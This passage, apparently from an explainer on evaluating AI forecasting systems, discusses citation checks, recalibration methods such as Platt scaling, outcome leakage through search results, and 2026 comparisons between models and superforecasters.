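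The auditor can still use outcomes to test whether faithful citations go with better calibration. Before the disputes end, she sorts the forecasts into those that pass and those that fail. A forecast passes if its cited articles exist and support their claims, removing those articles changes the estimate, and no uncited article affects it. Once the outcomes are known, she compares the two groups' calibration among forecasts with the same earlier and revised estimates.

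Suppose that, of the forecasts revised from 30% to 45%, 50 passed and 50 failed, and that strikes followed 24 of the passing forecasts and 32 of the failing ones. The revised probability was then 3 points too low for the passing forecasts and 19 points too low for the failing ones. But this 16-point difference is only 1.6 standard errors, and a study would need about 150 forecasts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The auditor should also compare disputes with similar press coverage, because when newspapers barely report a dispute, it may be harder both to find evidence to cite and to forecast the outcome.

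If forecasts that pass the citation checks turn out to be better calibrated than those that fail, readers can treat a failed check as a warning months before the outcome is known. If calibration doesn't differ, the checks are still useful to a reader who wants to correct a forecast when one of its cited facts changes.

### Recalibration

A developer who knows that a model's probabilities are systematically off can correct them with a formula. The most common is *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log odds by a slope *a* and adds a constant *b*:

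$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p = a\,\operatorname{logit}p + b$$

A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) use such a slope in *AIA Forecaster* to correct what they call hedging. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten independent search agents on each question. A supervising model then searches for facts that could settle the agents' disagreements, and the system multiplies the log odds of the combined forecast by a slope of √3 (about 1.73). They took this slope from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, so they didn't have to fit it to their own test questions.

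On 498 questions from ForecastBench, this correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Using a slope and constant learned from a different set of questions improved it to 0.1104, a little over half as much. A slope of about 1.7 also improved the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional forecasting record, so language models aren't the only forecasters that hedge.

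The same correction can make other forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the slope of √3 to its own averaged forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. The forecasts for questions and their negations also became less consistent with each other. For the port model, the slope would turn 45% into 41%, further from the observed 56%, and raise the Brier score on the 100 disputes from 0.259 to 0.268. It also stretches every revision. If the auditor corrects both the initial and revised estimates, they become 19% and 41%, and the revision grows from 59% to 102% of what the evidence warrants. The size of the revision then looks almost right, although the final probability is 15 points too low.

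Fitting the formula to a system's own past forecasts is safer. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), this cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The model still ranked likely events above unlikely ones as well as before, because a formula with a positive slope never changes the order of forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an improvement of 0.016 in the Brier score of forecasting bots on yes-or-no questions.

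One correction may not suit every kind of question. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on economic data series, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate constant for each source. The paper also warns that its estimates of the benefit may be too high, because the correction for one forecast could be fitted to other forecasts on the same question.

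Platt scaling would do almost nothing for the 200 disputes in the combined table, because it receives only the revised estimate, and 45% is close to the overall frequency of 45.5%. A correction for under-reaction has to use both estimates:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p = \operatorname{logit}p_{\text{earlier}} + c\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}p_{\text{revised}}-\operatorname{logit}p_{\text{earlier}}\bigr)$$

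With *c* = 1.7, the forecasts that rose from 30% become 56%, and those that fell from 60% become 35%. The developer should estimate *c* on one set of disputes and test it on another.

### Publishing a corrected number

After the correction, a reader sees 56% beside a paragraph supporting 45%. A correction can also undo a specific step in the reasoning. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 estimated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving the week, then lowered its estimate to 97% to allow for "low-but-non-zero unknowns". Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns 97% into 99.8%, which reverses that reduction. The same mismatch between number and rationale arises if a developer replaces the stated number with a better-calibrated one from a probe of the model's activations.

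*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) avoids the mismatch by computing the final probability from a stated starting probability and one odds multiplier per factor. In that format, a later correction can appear as one more multiplier. For the port forecast, the operator could publish this:

| | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 45% | The rationale and its cited articles |
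| Statistical correction | odds × 1.6 | 200 resolved forecasts, with the formula and the date of the fit |
| Published forecast | 56% | Both |

The citations apply only to the first row. Asking the model to rewrite its paragraph to justify 56% would produce a post-rationalisation, because the correction did not come from the articles. If the ledger shows that the model underweights strike votes, the operator can explain the correction better by changing the vote's weight than by adjusting the total.

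### Leaked outcomes

Tests on questions whose outcomes are already known give results quickly, but the model may find the answers in its search results. Such leaks exaggerate the benefit of revising, because the model gives its first estimate before it reads anything and only the revised estimate is affected. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, gpt-oss-120b's forecasts were hardly better with articles free of later information than with no articles, so leaks accounted for almost all of its apparent gain from reading.

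A page can reveal an outcome without mentioning it. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the date-filtered search returned a timeline that ran to 2025 and listed no war. DuckDuckGo's date filter did even worse than Google's. For 55% of questions, it let through at least one page that revealed the answer.

Filtering the text of each search result reduces leakage but makes it harder to measure how much there was. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave four models search results that had passed either a date filter alone or both a date filter and a content filter. The models scored 13 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale with the date filter alone, a larger gap than the 11 points within which all 27 model configurations in the main benchmark fell. Some of the difference isn't due to leakage, because the content filter removed about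 three fifths of the results, including legitimate material such as published schedules of future events. Even after content filtering, 1.4% of the results contained facts from after the cutoff date.

Leaks can badly affect one model even when the average leak rate is low. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked the answer, and removing every suspicious forecast changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. Yet gpt-oss-120b, which seemed to be the best model on their market questions, had received leaked information on 57% of them. They also ran the system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that had closed by the end of the study, its Brier score was 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, so retrieved evidence can be useful even when it doesn't contain the answer.

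Leaked answers can also distort a recalibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% to 100 events in genuine forecasts, and 70 of them happen. It also assigns only 70% to 50 events whose outcomes had leaked to it, and all 50 happen. In total, 120 of the 150 events happen, so a correction fitted to these results raises 70% to 80%. On live questions, the corrected forecasts would be 10 points too high.

Models can also get answers from their training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search. The accuracy gap between large commercial models and small local ones was 35.8% on the full set and 8.9% on questions resolved after every model's training had ended. Li and colleagues also try to separate old questions from new ones, but they count questions resolved from 30 June 2025 as new even though they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's training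 cutoff as January 2026. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead splits each rationale into single claims and dates each one. This could catch knowledge the model wasn't supposed to have, but not if that knowledge changed the probability without appearing in the rationale.

### Where 2026 models stand

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on live questions. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. *The copier line* adds that half of the superforecasters' overall score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

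Metaculus compared ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. The bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 higher. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

These results measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and resolution. There is less direct evidence on calibration, and it is mixed. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four agents on 104 matches and found all of them underconfident about their favourites. Gemini had the lowest ECE (0.068) but the worst Brier score. The ECE was 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT and 0.116 for Claude. With so few matches, calibration gaps of this size are 1.4 to 2.4 standard errors. The agents also mostly picked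 the same teams, and favourites did unusually well in this tournament, which may be why all four looked underconfident.

By contrast, the model that predicted its own success on conjectures was extremely overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions instead of forecasts, found that newer models were not always better calibrated. An auditor therefore has to measure calibration on the kind of question the system will answer.

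Showing a model market prices can hide its own calibration. *Do Your Own Research* withholds market prices because models converge on them when they are shown. If the port model copied well-calibrated prices, its forecasts would be well calibrated even if the articles had no effect on them.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) comes close to testing revisions. It measures the ECE of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, both without tools and with search. An auditor could treat each model's answer without tools as its earlier estimate and its answer with search as the revised one, then group the questions by both estimates. With ten equally filled bands spread over the whole probability scale, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.06 on 287 questions by chance, so small differences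 between models would be weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.
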